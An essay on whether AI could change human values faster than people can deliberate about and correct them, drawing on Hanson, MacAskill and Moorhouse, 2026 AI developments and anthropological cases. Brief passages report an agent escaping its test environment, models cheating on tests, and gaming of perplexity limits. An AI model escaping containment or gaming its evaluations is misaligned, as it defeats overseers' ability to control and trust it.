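# The speed of AI-driven value change and the time left for deliberation

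## The argument from speed

Human values change from one generation to the next. People in most countries today think differently from their ancestors of a few centuries ago about slavery, marriage, religion and the obedience that children owe their parents. AI systems may come to hold values of their own, and they may also change the values of the people who consult them, work beside them or live in the economy they help to build. Some writers hold that all this differs from ordinary change between human generations only in degree, which we call the continuity claim. The speed argument is a common reply. It accepts that values have changed before, but holds that earlier changes took decades, which left time for argument, experience and correction, while AI could bring as much change within a few years.

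Value change is a lasting change in what people, or AI systems, hold to be good, right or worth wanting. A family that gives up meat has changed its values if it has come to think eating meat is wrong, but not if it is only responding to a higher price. As a talk abstract in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* explains, textbook decision theory separates values from beliefs about facts and expects only the beliefs to change with learning. But someone who learns that fish feel pain may end up with a new belief, a new value or both, and often could not say which.

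Value drift is value change that nobody steers and that may or may not be an improvement. Deliberation is weighing reasons, alone or together, before or while adopting a value. Feedback delay is the time between adopting a norm and being able to see how it affects people's lives. Suppose a society decides that grown children owe their parents no care. Couples who raise children under the new norm will find out what it means for them when they are old, so the feedback delay is about thirty or forty years.

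### Hanson's reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon

The economist Robin Hanson has defended the continuity claim for more than a decade. In one early defense, he criticized a chapter on the "intelligence explosion" by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two writers on the risks of advanced AI. They warned that machines could surpass people in manufacturing, science, charm and strategy, and that a machine might incidentally destroy the things humans value if nobody had programmed it to preserve them. They wanted progress to slow until researchers knew how to build AI with stable and desirable goals.

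Hanson's 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion" starts from three long trends. Humanity's total capacity has grown, which at first allowed more people and lately also allows richer ones. That growth has sped up in sudden jumps, with the transitions from primates to humans, then to farming, then to industry. The values people show in words and deeds have also changed faster whenever capacity changed faster. Because lifespans have held steady or lengthened, a single life now takes in more change in both capacity and values than it used to. Older people therefore share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike, and this conflict gets worse as change speeds up.

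That derivation doesn't depend on computers. To show this, Hanson quotes Muehlhauser and Salamon's warning with "descendant" in place of "machine" or "AI", and the passage still makes sense as a worry about grandchildren. He writes that what matters is that our descendants could have more capacity and different values, and that it "doesn't matter much" whether they are "machines or biological meat".

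He is harsher about the remedy. Parents have always tried to imprint their values on their children, with modest success, and Hanson thinks Muehlhauser and Salamon want something far more thorough. He calls it value totalitarianism: central powers prevent unwanted value change by controlling everything that bears on values, and sacrifice growth until they are sure of that control. He doubts that it would work and dislikes the concentration of power it would take, but still allows it a place among the possible responses. He also makes a concession that is easy to miss. Faster change would sharpen conflict with or without AI, but control this complete does seem to require AI. (The person who later reposted the comment was confident that Muehlhauser and Salamon would not accept this description of their view.)

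Readers of the repost mostly objected on grounds other than speed. One argued that a computer virus is also a human creation, yet nobody concludes that we should treat it like a child, so somebody has to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Another noted that human generations have quarrelled over gods and enemies, whereas an AI might want to turn the Earth and its occupants into computing material. If these readers are right, AI-driven value change could be terrible at any speed. The speed argument is more modest, because a person can make it while granting Hanson that AIs are descendants of a sort.

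In April 2023, with ChatGPT newly famous, Hanson put the case more tightly. Humans are culturally very plastic. Cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change. Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all of that holds, people now alive may well overlap with descendants whose values are foreign to them, even if nobody builds advanced AI. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, put part of the alarm about AI down to "fear of change". He takes the same line in *AI is Acceleration*: most issues that people have with AI are issues they have with the future, and AI may only bring them sooner. (He adds there that modern culture outside work is already drifting in a harmful direction, which is a separate theory.)

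In one of the recorded conversations about AI that Lantz (2023) paraphrased in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson gives the figures behind this kind of extrapolation. The economy was doubling about every 250,000 years 20,000 years ago and about every thousand years a few centuries ago, and it now doubles about every fifteen years. The latest jump was therefore nearly seventyfold, and another of that size would bear out Hanson's fiftyfold forecast. But the pattern has only two jumps, and the inference from economic growth to value change rests on a rough historical correlation. Anyone who doubts that the forecast would hold for humans without AI has a reason to think AI makes more of a difference than Hanson allows.

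### The speed argument in premises

The speed argument usually turns up as a remark in passing. Written out, it goes something like this:

1. Value drift among humans has usually taken decades or longer.
2. Those decades allow people to argue about a new value, to live with it, and to correct it if it goes badly.
3. AI could shorten the change to a few years, but could not shorten by nearly as much the time that argument, experience and correction need.
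4. So under AI-driven change more mistaken values will go uncorrected, or people will notice the mistake only when it has become very hard to undo.

The conclusion only compares fast change with slow change, so it does not require that slow change be good or that AI have bad values. Someone who expects AI to improve human values on average could still accept it, because even a good process produces mistakes, and the argument is about what happens to those mistakes.

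The third premise is asymmetric acceleration: some processes, such as technology, speed up while others, such as human thought and growing up, keep their pace. The part about technology is a forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for instance, projects that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. On the human side, Dai worries in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that even well-meaning AIs could give humans so much power so quickly, or put them in situations so novel, that their moral development could not keep up. He grants that new addictions and other hazardous inventions would arrive without AI, but expects AI to make things worse by speeding up the inventions more than the understanding of how to handle them.

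*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) offers some support for the last step, from haste to lasting error. It warns that rapid change makes systems more likely to become entrenched before anyone has given them adequate ethical scrutiny. This warning is about technical systems, and it applies to values only if values become entrenched along with them. That seems plausible where people have rearranged their jobs, laws and friendships around the systems, and less plausible elsewhere.

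Hanson would attack the second premise. In the conversation with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, as Lantz reports it, he calls argument a relatively weak source of value change and says that people's attitudes follow changes in the world. If Hanson is right, the decades that defenders of the speed argument value contained less deliberation than they suppose, and a faster process would have less of it to destroy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up the same point in his answer to Hanson. The point doesn't defeat the premise, though, because people can also drop a norm after living with its results, even if no one has argued them out of it.

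Another of Hanson's remarks arguably supports the other side. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, asked him what would be unfair about trying to lower the risk that descendants abandon what people now care about. He replied in part that if people in 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about computers before building any, they probably would not have come up with much, because people learn about many things only by doing them. He meant this as an argument against waiting. But if people learn what a way of life is like mainly by living it, then faster thinking is a poor substitute for years of experience, and the third premise looks stronger.

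### Where Hanson and his critics differ about pace

Hanson accepts that faster change is worse for those who live through it, and his 2012 argument relies on this, but he denies that it makes AI a new kind of problem. In May 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told him that the rate of change was the key factor. People could accept each generation changing by one per cent, Aaronson said, even if the changes eventually added up to something enormous, but an abrupt replacement would leave them much less chance to influence whatever was replacing them. Hanson replied, in Lantz's paraphrase, that perhaps the worry was then just about slowing down change in general, rather than about AI in particular.

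Aaronson could have agreed with that, because the speed argument also describes a difference of degree and so is compatible with the continuity claim as stated. A commenter under *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* accepts both, saying that value drift is not specific to AI but that AI makes it urgent because all change is much faster with AIs. Hanson and his critics disagree about what follows. Hanson tends to infer that we should treat AI roughly as we have treated earlier descendants, whom we let change. His critics think that letting them change was tolerable only at the old pace.

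### Three things called speed

Hanson (2025) answers the critics directly but briefly in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He reports that some people defend treating AI as a special case by saying it might change faster than other descendants. He replies that human culture would change pretty fast anyway, and that he is not sure why he should care about "clock time" rather than the rate at which the creatures concerned experience events. Whether this reply works depends on what "faster" means, since it can refer to at least three quantities.

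One measure of speed is change per calendar year. Hanson's doubt seems right for this measure, and his own work on brain emulations shows why. An emulation, or "em", would be a software copy of a particular human brain. On The Jim Rutt Show he estimated that an economy of ems could double about every month, 180 times faster than ours, which takes fifteen years. He also noted that ems could change how fast they run. If they thought 180 times faster than we do, their economy would seem to them to grow about as fast as ours seems to us. If we knew only how much their values changed in a calendar year, we would know almost nothing about whether they had had time to think.

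Hanson's 2012 argument uses change per human lifetime, which measures how unfamiliar a society's values have become to a person by old age. This depends on lifespan as well as the pace of change. If people lived twice as long while values kept changing at the same yearly rate, each person would see twice the change and would probably resent more of it, yet nobody would have less time to find and fix a bad norm. Change per lifetime therefore predicts conflict but is little help in identifying error, since old people's dislike of a new value is weak evidence that the value is mistaken.

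The speed argument depends on how fast norms change relative to how fast people can correct them. Roughly, the comparison is between the feedback delay plus the time people need to deliberate and act on what they have seen, and the time before the norm changes again or becomes too hard to reverse. The norm about caring for parents, discussed earlier, has a feedback delay of thirty years. A society that revises its family norms every sixty years sees how one arrangement turns out before it adopts the next. If it revises them every three years, it has made ten revisions before the first results come in. Those results will also be hard to interpret, because nobody lived under any single norm for more than three years.

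This ratio can be bad even when the calendar pace is slow, as in a society that drifts for centuries and jails its critics. An office that quickly adopts a new way of running meetings can have a fine ratio, because it will know within weeks whether to drop the change. The ratio still matters, despite the point about clock time, wherever the people who must do the correcting think and age at the human rate.

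That last condition came up in Hanson's talk with Mowshowitz. Hanson said he did not expect change to outrun our ability to adapt, even if the economy doubled every year. Mowshowitz thought we were already near the limit and asked who "we" were. Hanson answered that he meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. If those actors are ems or AIs, correction could keep up with change among them while humans fall hopelessly behind, and both men would be right about the group they had in mind.

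If the problem is a ratio, speeding up correction is an alternative to slowing down. AI might help people find the flaws in an argument or spot early signs that a norm is doing harm. Hanson suggests in the 2025 piece that humans might have a long period in which to react to what AIs do and reward some behaviours over others, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares, on his reading, assume that all influence comes early and then stops. How much AI could shorten the feedback delay is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies from norm to norm. No tool can shorten the years a child takes to grow up, so some effects of norms on children will still be slow to appear.

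### AI as a brake

AI could also let groups stop their values from changing. Parents have always found it hard to shield their children from the surrounding culture. They have to check the books and find the teachers, and then the children grow up and leave. AI could write a church thousands of novels that fit its teaching and are as gripping as anything outside. It could tutor a child to a high standard in calculus without ever mentioning evolution, and check every message for signs of doubt. If medicine also kept the elders alive for centuries, the same leaders could stay in charge all that time.

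Hanson fears something like this for a whole civilisation. In Lantz's account, he tells Grace that humanity might coordinate globally to keep its descendants from changing much, and might stay in the solar system and slowly decay. His 2012 comment already mentions the revulsion people feel at children so committed to certain teachings that they can no longer question them.

A frozen value is no easier to correct than one that changes too fast. Evidence of its effects on people may accumulate for decades without anyone in the group acting on it. The two dangers could also reinforce each other. If the culture outside begins to change at a frightening rate, parents and congregations will have to decide quickly how far to isolate themselves, and a group that isolates itself well may never reconsider that decision.

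## The last century compressed into ten years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, forecast that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Before defending the forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they try to convey that pace by listing the discoveries, inventions and political movements of 1925 to 2025 and asking the reader to imagine all of them happening in the decade after 1925.

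In the compressed timeline, an event that happened forty years after 1925 happens after only four. Pilots make the first nonstop flight across the Pacific in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. When the European empires dissolve, thirty new states write their constitutions within a year. Diplomats found the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months.

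The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, shrinks from thirteen days to 31 hours. President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. On a Soviet submarine, the officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain, who wrongly believes that war has begun, out of launching a nuclear torpedo. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote the president's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations and wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". He thought the extra days had changed the outcome, though he was not a neutral judge, since he had helped to make the decision and it had turned out well.

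### Uniform and asymmetric acceleration

If everything had sped up tenfold, including people, Kennedy's twenty minutes would have felt to him like more than three hours, and history would have taken the same course in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant this, which is in effect Hanson's point about clock time. They worry about asymmetric acceleration, where speeding up one process has the same effect as slowing down all the others, including human thought and the many institutions that run on fixed schedules.

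They therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment. The century lasts its full length and produces all the same technology, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time. In that time people have to do their jobs, follow the news, choose governments and work out what to think about the atomic bomb. They have less time to understand each development and are under more pressure to act on it, so they are more likely to make a serious mistake.

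Both versions take away time to think about values, but the compressed decade also takes away the time people need to grow up and see how their upbringing affected them. In the sleepy century, a child born in 1925 still turns thirty in 1955. Generations replace one another at the usual pace, and a norm about raising children has time to show its effects, even if people have few waking hours to study them. In the compressed decade, the same child is only ten at the end.

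MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster progress would pose distinctive problems because humans would struggle to make decisions quickly enough, and that people should prepare for those problems now. They expect it could also bring much longer healthy lives and great material abundance. They explicitly do not argue that it would be worse than progress at the usual pace, so a reader can accept their argument and still prefer the fast decade.

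MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a decade because they think AI could make total research effort grow much faster. On the trends they describe, the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. The number of AI "researchers" that companies could run would therefore grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. If humans and AIs each contributed one unit of research effort, a year later humans would contribute about 1.05 units and AIs 25, raising the total from 2 to about 26. Discoveries wouldn't necessarily come thirteen times as fast, because much research has to wait for experiments. They expect the biggest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug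 development.

### From fast technology to fast value change

The list for 1925 to 2025 includes changes in values, such as universal human rights, feminism, animal rights and environmentalism, as well as fascism and state communism. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine that these social changes accelerated along with the inventions. Their forecast concerns technology, however, and they leave open whether values would change at anything like the same rate.

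Asymmetric acceleration is a reason to doubt that values would speed up too. If human thought and learning keep their old pace, and people's values change through thought and learning, then values should also change at roughly their old pace. For example, American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960. In the compressed decade, the approval comes in mid-1928, six and a half years before the decade ends, so every adult alive at the end grew up before the pill. To the extent that attitudes to sex and marriage changed because people who had grown up with the pill replaced people who had not, that change could not happen within the decade.

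We would then have old values in a new world. That could be very bad, but it is a different problem from values changing too fast to correct. The speed argument applies only if something other than cohort replacement drives the change. Adults might revise their views in middle age much more than they do now, as we would expect if, as Hanson assumes, values follow capacity. AI systems might also hold values of their own, which developers can change in the next round of training.

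Fast technology could also change values through institutions, which is a less obvious route. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a rapid series of decisions that will be hard to reverse, including what rights digital beings should have and who may claim resources in space. Suppose a legislature hurriedly decides the rights of digital beings in a month. Most adults keep their views, but their children grow up in a society where, say, software is property, and come to find this natural. Opinion surveys would show slow, ordinary value change over thirty years, even though legislators deliberated for only a month over the decision that set its direction. This seems the most plausible way for fast technology to produce badly considered values in humans, and measures of how quickly attitudes change would miss it.

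### The pace in late 2026

Mathematics has sped up about as much as anyone forecast. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the company had fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and settled special cases of another 27 per cent, though it withdrew three of the proofs within days. The average result took about three hours of computing, which the paper estimates very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Five years earlier, AI systems had struggled with word problems for schoolchildren. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The blogger djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*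 that dozens of open problems have been solved within a few months and that this is unprecedented in the history of science.

Acceleration is uneven even within mathematics, because a machine can produce a proof in an afternoon that people then need months or years to absorb. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He had no doubt that mathematicians would find new uses, some of them practical, if and when they understood the ideas in all 372 papers. Partly for that reason, he wanted to keep human understanding at the centre of the work.

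Mathematicians have also begun to argue about what their profession is for. Two days after the release, the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting its readers' gut feelings in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One contributor, Tim Santens, wrote that mathematics as a research discipline would have to undergo "a massive transformation". A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, partly because mathematicians had not asked for the work, and drew a good deal of mockery. Part of the dispute is about values, since the release gives a great deal to people who prize theorems for their own sake but may leave those who prize working them out feeling robbed. People were writing within days of a shock, though, and it is too early to say whether any of them have changed their minds about what is worth doing.

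Productivity in the wider economy, however, is growing far too slowly to fit a century of progress into ten years. In its November 2026 release *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. At that rate, output per hour would grow about eightfold in a century. The same growth in ten years would require a rise of about 23 per cent a year. Productivity is only a rough stand-in for technological progress, but differences in definition can't explain a gap that wide.

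Those who compare AI to electricity think new methods can arrive quickly while products, adoption and the reorganisation of work still take decades. Electric power took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their plants around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Safety slows progress further. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on public roads could kill someone, whereas a program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

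This view predicts rapid progress in mathematics and ordinary productivity growth, so 2026 counts somewhat in its favour. But the same figures would also appear shortly before a takeoff, and they may be a poor guide to values. A company has to reorganise its work before AI makes it much more productive, while a woman can ask a chatbot whether she owes her father forgiveness without any such preparation. Some values could therefore change well before the productivity statistics do.

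New capabilities can also use up the time for deliberation before many people have adopted them. In the autumn of 2026, Dean Ball, who heads a group at OpenAI that studies long-term questions, gave a lecture at Harvard while engineers were rushing to deal with security flaws that AI systems had found in internet infrastructure. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), the essay he adapted from the lecture, he calls this "the urgent matter this month" and expects another next month. Ball, whose company's products cause some of these emergencies, thinks that governments will probably make much of their AI policy amid them, and that their constant arrival makes it hard to think about where society is heading.

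### Can AI speed up deliberation too?

If AI made people deliberate faster as well, the acceleration would be less uneven. The best-known test is an experiment with the Habermas Machine, a language model inspired by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action. Tessler et al. (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained it to do the job of a human mediator. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. The model used these opinions to draft statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, the members criticised them, and the model produced a revised version.

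Tessler et al. trained their model to write statements that people would approve of. They collected people's responses over several rounds, trained the model on examples, and used a reward model, a second system that learns to predict how people will rate a statement. The experiments involved 5,734 participants, with British groups discussing Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage, climate change and universal childcare. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many also moved towards a shared position. Groups were less divided after mediation, but the study found no such effect when people only read one another's opinions. The statements included dissenting views prominently instead of just repeating the majority view.

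Tessler et al. describe the method as time-efficient, and it clearly is for drafting. But agreement is the wrong measure for the speed argument, because a group can agree on a mistake, and a system that has learned to write statements people approve of won't necessarily warn them about it. The childcare groups also learned nothing new about how children fare under universal childcare.

Later work has done little to change this. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* surveys systems that represent people's judgements in a collective decision and systems that help run public discussions. It reports much speculation and many demonstrations, but relatively few tests of whether the systems work. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the experiment in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side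 of democratic participation. If that side matters, some of the slowness was useful. Two neighbours who spend six evenings arguing about a mosque may come to trust each other, which might not happen if they approved a well-written paragraph on the first evening.

Suppose a town has to decide whether children under twelve may have AI companions. In an afternoon, an AI could collect the arguments, show each parent the best case against their own view, and draft a rule that most of them would accept. But the parents would still need time to read the arguments and get used to the idea that they might be wrong, the council would still meet once a month, and everyone would have to wait for the children to grow up to see how the rule affected them. If correcting a bad rule takes two years of argument, one year of legislation and fifteen years of watching the children, then making the argument ten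 times faster with AI cuts the total from eighteen years to a little over sixteen.

Spotting early signs of harm in the children's speech or friendships would shorten the wait, but only if researchers already knew which signs predict trouble later. They wouldn't know this for a really new way of growing up, because nobody would have grown up that way yet.

A program can check a mathematical proof, but not whether a norm is good. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, but once a mathematician has confirmed this for a result, they can rely on it without following the argument. People who receive a brilliant AI argument for a new norm must either work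 through it at their own speed or take the AI's word for it, which saves time by giving up the deliberation. MacAskill and Moorhouse are fairly hopeful about AI advisers and want people to build tools for collective decision-making before the rapid period begins. But they too think that human brains and institutional schedules would limit how much the advisers could help, and that trial and error over human lifetimes would be too slow.

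### Proposals to buy time

Another response is to delay technology. The most ambitious version is the long reflection, an idea MacAskill developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord imagines humanity first making itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then taking as long as it needs to work out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. Most people would carry on with their lives in the meantime.

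The long reflection would restore the time for deliberation that the compressed decade takes away. But somebody would have to stop the impatient from going ahead, and Hanson's complaint about central control would apply to them. If people learn about many things only by doing them, as Hanson told Grace, a cautious civilisation could also argue for centuries and learn little. MacAskill partly answers this in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he favours a morally exploratory world, in which different societies try different ways of living. A bigger difficulty is that the long reflection starts only once humanity is safe, but many of the decisions that are hard to reverse would come during the rush beforehand.

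AI companies' proposals from late 2026 are much smaller. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Setting limits relative to people is close to the speed argument, which also compares the pace of AI with what humans can keep up with. But the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, and a society could meet that condition without knowing how the models were affecting its values.

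Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as their essay, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. However, OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, so it has shown some willingness to stop.

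They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published OpenAI's scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity describes a model only after the first stage of training, so it misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good results. He also argued that perplexity is easy to game and that a cap on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

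Ivanov roughly estimates that leak in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity, scores on a general index of capability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress. On the generous assumption that all other technology slowed down to match, the compressed decade would become two, and the people in the sleepy century would be awake for three hours and twenty minutes a day.

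Anthropic has also adopted some delays. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day that Altman and Brockman published their essay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait fourteen days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks may be enough to catch a model that cheats on its tests, but learning how a model affects the people who grow up with it would take fifteen or twenty years, and few people would accept waiting that long between all models. A delay that long is easier to defend for particular uses, such as companions for small children, than for AI as a whole.

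## Steel axes, the Manus and the idea of future shock

The compressed century is hypothetical, but in the twentieth century outsiders' tools and ideas overturned life in some small societies within a generation, and in a few places an anthropologist observed the change. In one famous account, a gift of steel axes wrecks a people's values in about twenty years. In another, the Manus remake almost their entire way of life in less than ten years and are better off for it. Later researchers found serious problems with both accounts.

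### The Yir Yoront

The American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp worked between 1933 and 1935 among the Yir Yoront, who hunted and fished on the west coast of Cape York Peninsula in northern Queensland. His *Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians* (1952) describes what happened when missionaries gave them steel axes. Life had changed slowly until then. A Dutch expedition recorded a few of the local people's belongings in 1623, and Sharp found every item still in use.

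Only grown men made and kept stone axes. The area had no suitable stone, so the heads came from quarries four hundred miles to the south, through a chain of trading partners. A Yir Yoront man gave his southern partner a dozen spears for one axe head, usually at the big dry-season gatherings where the clans also held initiations. Women used the axes more than men did, mainly for firewood, but a woman had to borrow one from her husband, father or older brother, and she called it "your axe", never "my axe". Younger men borrowed from older ones. Every Yir Yoront relationship had a senior and a junior party, and each loan reminded both of them who was senior.

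In 1915 Anglicans opened a mission about three days' march away. They sold steel axes and gave them away at Christmas parties, to women and boys as well as men. Many older men distrusted white people, with good reason, and stayed away. Some of them had only a stone axe and had to ask a wife or son to lend them a steel one. Women began to say "my axe". Men needed their trading partners less, and the gatherings became duller. Sharp reports that a man might prostitute his wife to near strangers for axes and other goods.

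All this happened without making anyone much richer. The steel axe lasted longer than the stone one, but people used it for roughly the same jobs, and by Sharp's account they spent any time they saved asleep. The upheaval came from who handed out the axes and who received them.

The axes also caused trouble for the myths. The Yir Yoront believed that the present copied a world their ancestors had fixed at the beginning of time. They knew that their neighbours forty-five miles north fished from bark canoes, and they had the materials to build one, but their own ancestors had had no canoes, so they kept swimming across crocodile-infested rivers with a log for support. Each clan had totems, which were animals, objects and activities that the myths tied to its ancestors. The stone axe was a totem of the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan. The steel axe might belong to that clan because it was an axe, or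 to the Head-to-the-East Corpse clan because it came from Europeans, who were white like ghosts, and ghosts belonged to that clan. Nobody came up with a myth to settle the matter, and Sharp thought people were starting to suspect that the old myths were wrong.

Sharp's theory is close to the speed argument. The Yir Yoront could fit a few novelties into their myths, but European goods were arriving faster than anyone could make up stories for them. He expected the belief system and the values it supported to break down, as he thought had already happened further south, where he saw mostly apathy. He admitted that he couldn't separate the effects of the axe from those of everything else arriving. The contact had also been violent, with cattlemen shooting about thirty people in 1864 and others around 1900. The change was not a loss for everybody, since women and boys readily took their new freedom,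 though Sharp thought it also left them insecure.

### Why the collapse did not come

In 1968 John Taylor, then a doctoral student, went to see what had become of the people in Sharp's paper. He chose Edward River, a mission settlement of about 280 people, where some Yir Yoront lived among neighbouring groups that Sharp had also studied. Taylor reports in *Goods and Gods* that adults and children could recite their main totems without hesitation, although the mission's records of baptisms and communions had led him to expect devout Christians who had given up their totems. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them.

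By then people had also made up some of the missing myths. In an old story, two brothers set fire to a huge grass hut full of sleeping people. In the version Taylor heard, those who got out first, unburnt, became white people, the slightly burnt became Chinese people or people of mixed descent, and the badly burnt became Aboriginal people and Torres Strait Islanders. Taylor thinks someone had added this part to a myth that worked well without it. But people didn't need a story of their own for everything. When he asked where the story place for feral pigs was, people told him that there must be one somewhere and that it probably belonged to a white man.

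Taylor traces Sharp's mistake to one clan of about forty people, for which Sharp had recorded more than 220 totems. If the other 25 clans had had as many, the totems would have covered some 5,000 things, nearly everything the Yir Yoront knew about, and an object with no place among them would have been a real threat. Taylor never found lists nearly that long. He thinks totems mark mythical events at particular places and so justify a clan's claim to its land, which a steel axe does not undermine. In his view, the distress Sharp saw was a temporary upset over how to get a regular supply of European goods.

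Sharp had seen that the myths were flexible. One man said he had a broken wrist and a blind wife because his ancestor had had them too. *Cosmos and society made correlative*, which is about another Aboriginal people, the Murinbata, uses Sharp's observation to argue that a tradition was fairly recent, though its holders thought it ancient.

Taylor's account is strong evidence against Sharp's prediction, but weaker evidence against the speed argument. More than thirty years had passed, enough for a generation to grow up with steel. In the early decades a government reserve had kept settlers out, and the missionaries had kept out guns, alcohol and the worst diseases. This gave people some time, which they used to adjust. By his last visit in 1988, Taylor was also describing widespread alcohol abuse, rape, theft, neglected children and fights that quite often ended in a killing. He doesn't say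 what caused these problems. But people at Edward River said they had no story for alcohol and didn't yet know how to use it, so their beliefs had survived but hadn't helped much with the worst of what came later.

### The Manus

Margaret Mead's *New Lives for Old* (1956) tells a much happier story about the Manus, a seafaring people of the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea. When she first lived with them in 1928, their houses stood on stilts over the lagoons. Each household believed that the ghost of a recently dead kinsman punished moral lapses with illness. When a couple married, their families exchanged food for shell ornaments, dogs' teeth and other durable goods. No young couple could afford exchanges on this scale, so older relatives lent them the means, and the couple spent years repaying the debt.

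When Mead returned in 1953, the village of Pere had moved ashore and merged with several others. In passages of her introduction that Roger Sandall reprints, she describes people trying to run a democratic community, educate their children, care for the old and the sick, and end feuds with their neighbours.

In between, the Allies had built a vast base there during the Second World War, and in October 1946 Paliau Maloat, a former police officer from the nearby island of Baluan, had announced what he called the New Way. He wanted to unite villages across ethnic lines, have men and women live as equals, and abolish hereditary rank and the marriage exchanges. Many high-ranking elders opposed him, but he won over most others who heard him.

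Paliau had been thinking about the exchanges for a long time. Smith (2025) recounts in *Paliau Movement* that Paliau had always watched them rather as an outsider would. When people fell ill afterwards, he blamed exhaustion and hunger, while others blamed ghosts. He also saw elders take the earnings of young men who came home from working abroad. The reforms took only a few years, but they followed decades of living with the old norm, so the case is a weaker counterexample to the speed argument than it looks.

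Mead concluded that people can remake their lives "quickly, happily, without violence, without madness", and that nobody has to force them. She drew on the case to develop a theory that favours rapid change over piecemeal change. She reasoned that a society's habits support one another, so each old habit people keep pulls them back towards the rest. She even thought that people would take up new technology more easily if they also changed their houses, clothes and food. The migrants' earnings show how keeping an old custom could hold people back. As long as the marriage exchanges continued, a young man could earn more and still have nothing to invest, because his elders had the first claim on his earnings.

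The British anthropologist Peter Worsley (1957), in *Margaret Mead*, complained of vague impressions and short visits. Mead's first stay with the Manus lasted about six months, and the National Academy of Sciences (2024) gives the same length for her second. Worsley also noted that much the same thing had happened in the Solomon Islands and elsewhere in Melanesia. This weakens Mead's story a little but arguably supports her theory, since a pattern in several places is better evidence than a single case.

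Her research assistant, Theodore Schwartz, found a bigger problem. In February 1947 a man named Wapei had announced that Jesus had told him in a dream that the dead would return on Sunday, bringing all the wealth of the whites. People stopped fishing and gardening, shook violently and threw their possessions into the sea. Some destroyed their canoes. After a second Sunday passed without the dead returning, one of Wapei's brothers beheaded him, as Wapei had asked his brothers to do if he was wrong. The excitement, which the Manus called the Noise, spread to other villages and died out within three months.

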